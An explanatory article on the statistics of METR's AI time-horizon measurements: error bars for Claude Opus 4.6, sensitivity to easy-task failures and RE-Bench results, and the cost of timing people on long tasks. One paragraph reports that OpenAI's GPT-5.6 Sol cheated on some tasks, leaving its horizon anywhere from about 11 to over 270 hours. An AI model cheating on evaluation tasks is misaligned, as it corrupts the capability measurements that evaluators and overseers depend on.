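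These differences leave Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon with an error bar from 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, so dates calculated from them at the current pace differ by 13 months. The upper limit is much further from the central estimate than the lower one because METR had plenty of shorter tasks to rule out a two-hour horizon, but almost none long enough to rule out a 50-hour one.

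With so few long tasks, the fitted curve depends heavily on results that should hardly matter, such as occasional failures on easy tasks. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the model's actual results were worse. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the horizon.

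A few tasks also had surprising influence. Leaving out the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on four problems. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those problems, and METR thinks the model may simply be good at that kind of work.

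METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, along with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert quotes METR as calling this range "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". If an error bar extends past the longest task, it reflects the fitted curve more than the model, so forecasters should treat the bar's upper end as unknown.

In June, METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. At the current pace, time horizons would take more than 16 months to grow from the lowest figure to the highest.

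Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and METR's November update added some, but timing people on them takes a lot of skilled work. Getting two successful times for each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours, more than the combined length of all the attempts METR collected for its 2025 paper. If half the attempts failed, as they did for that paper, the total could double. For 50 month-long tasks, the successful attempts alone would take more than eight years of one person's work.

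Hiring more people would spread out the work of timing tasks, but each person would still need a month to finish a month-long task. At the current pace, AI time horizons grow by about a fifth in that month. If METR started timing people on year-long tasks today, horizons would have grown tenfold by the time it got its first results. Anyone who wants a figure sooner has to estimate how long the tasks would take people.
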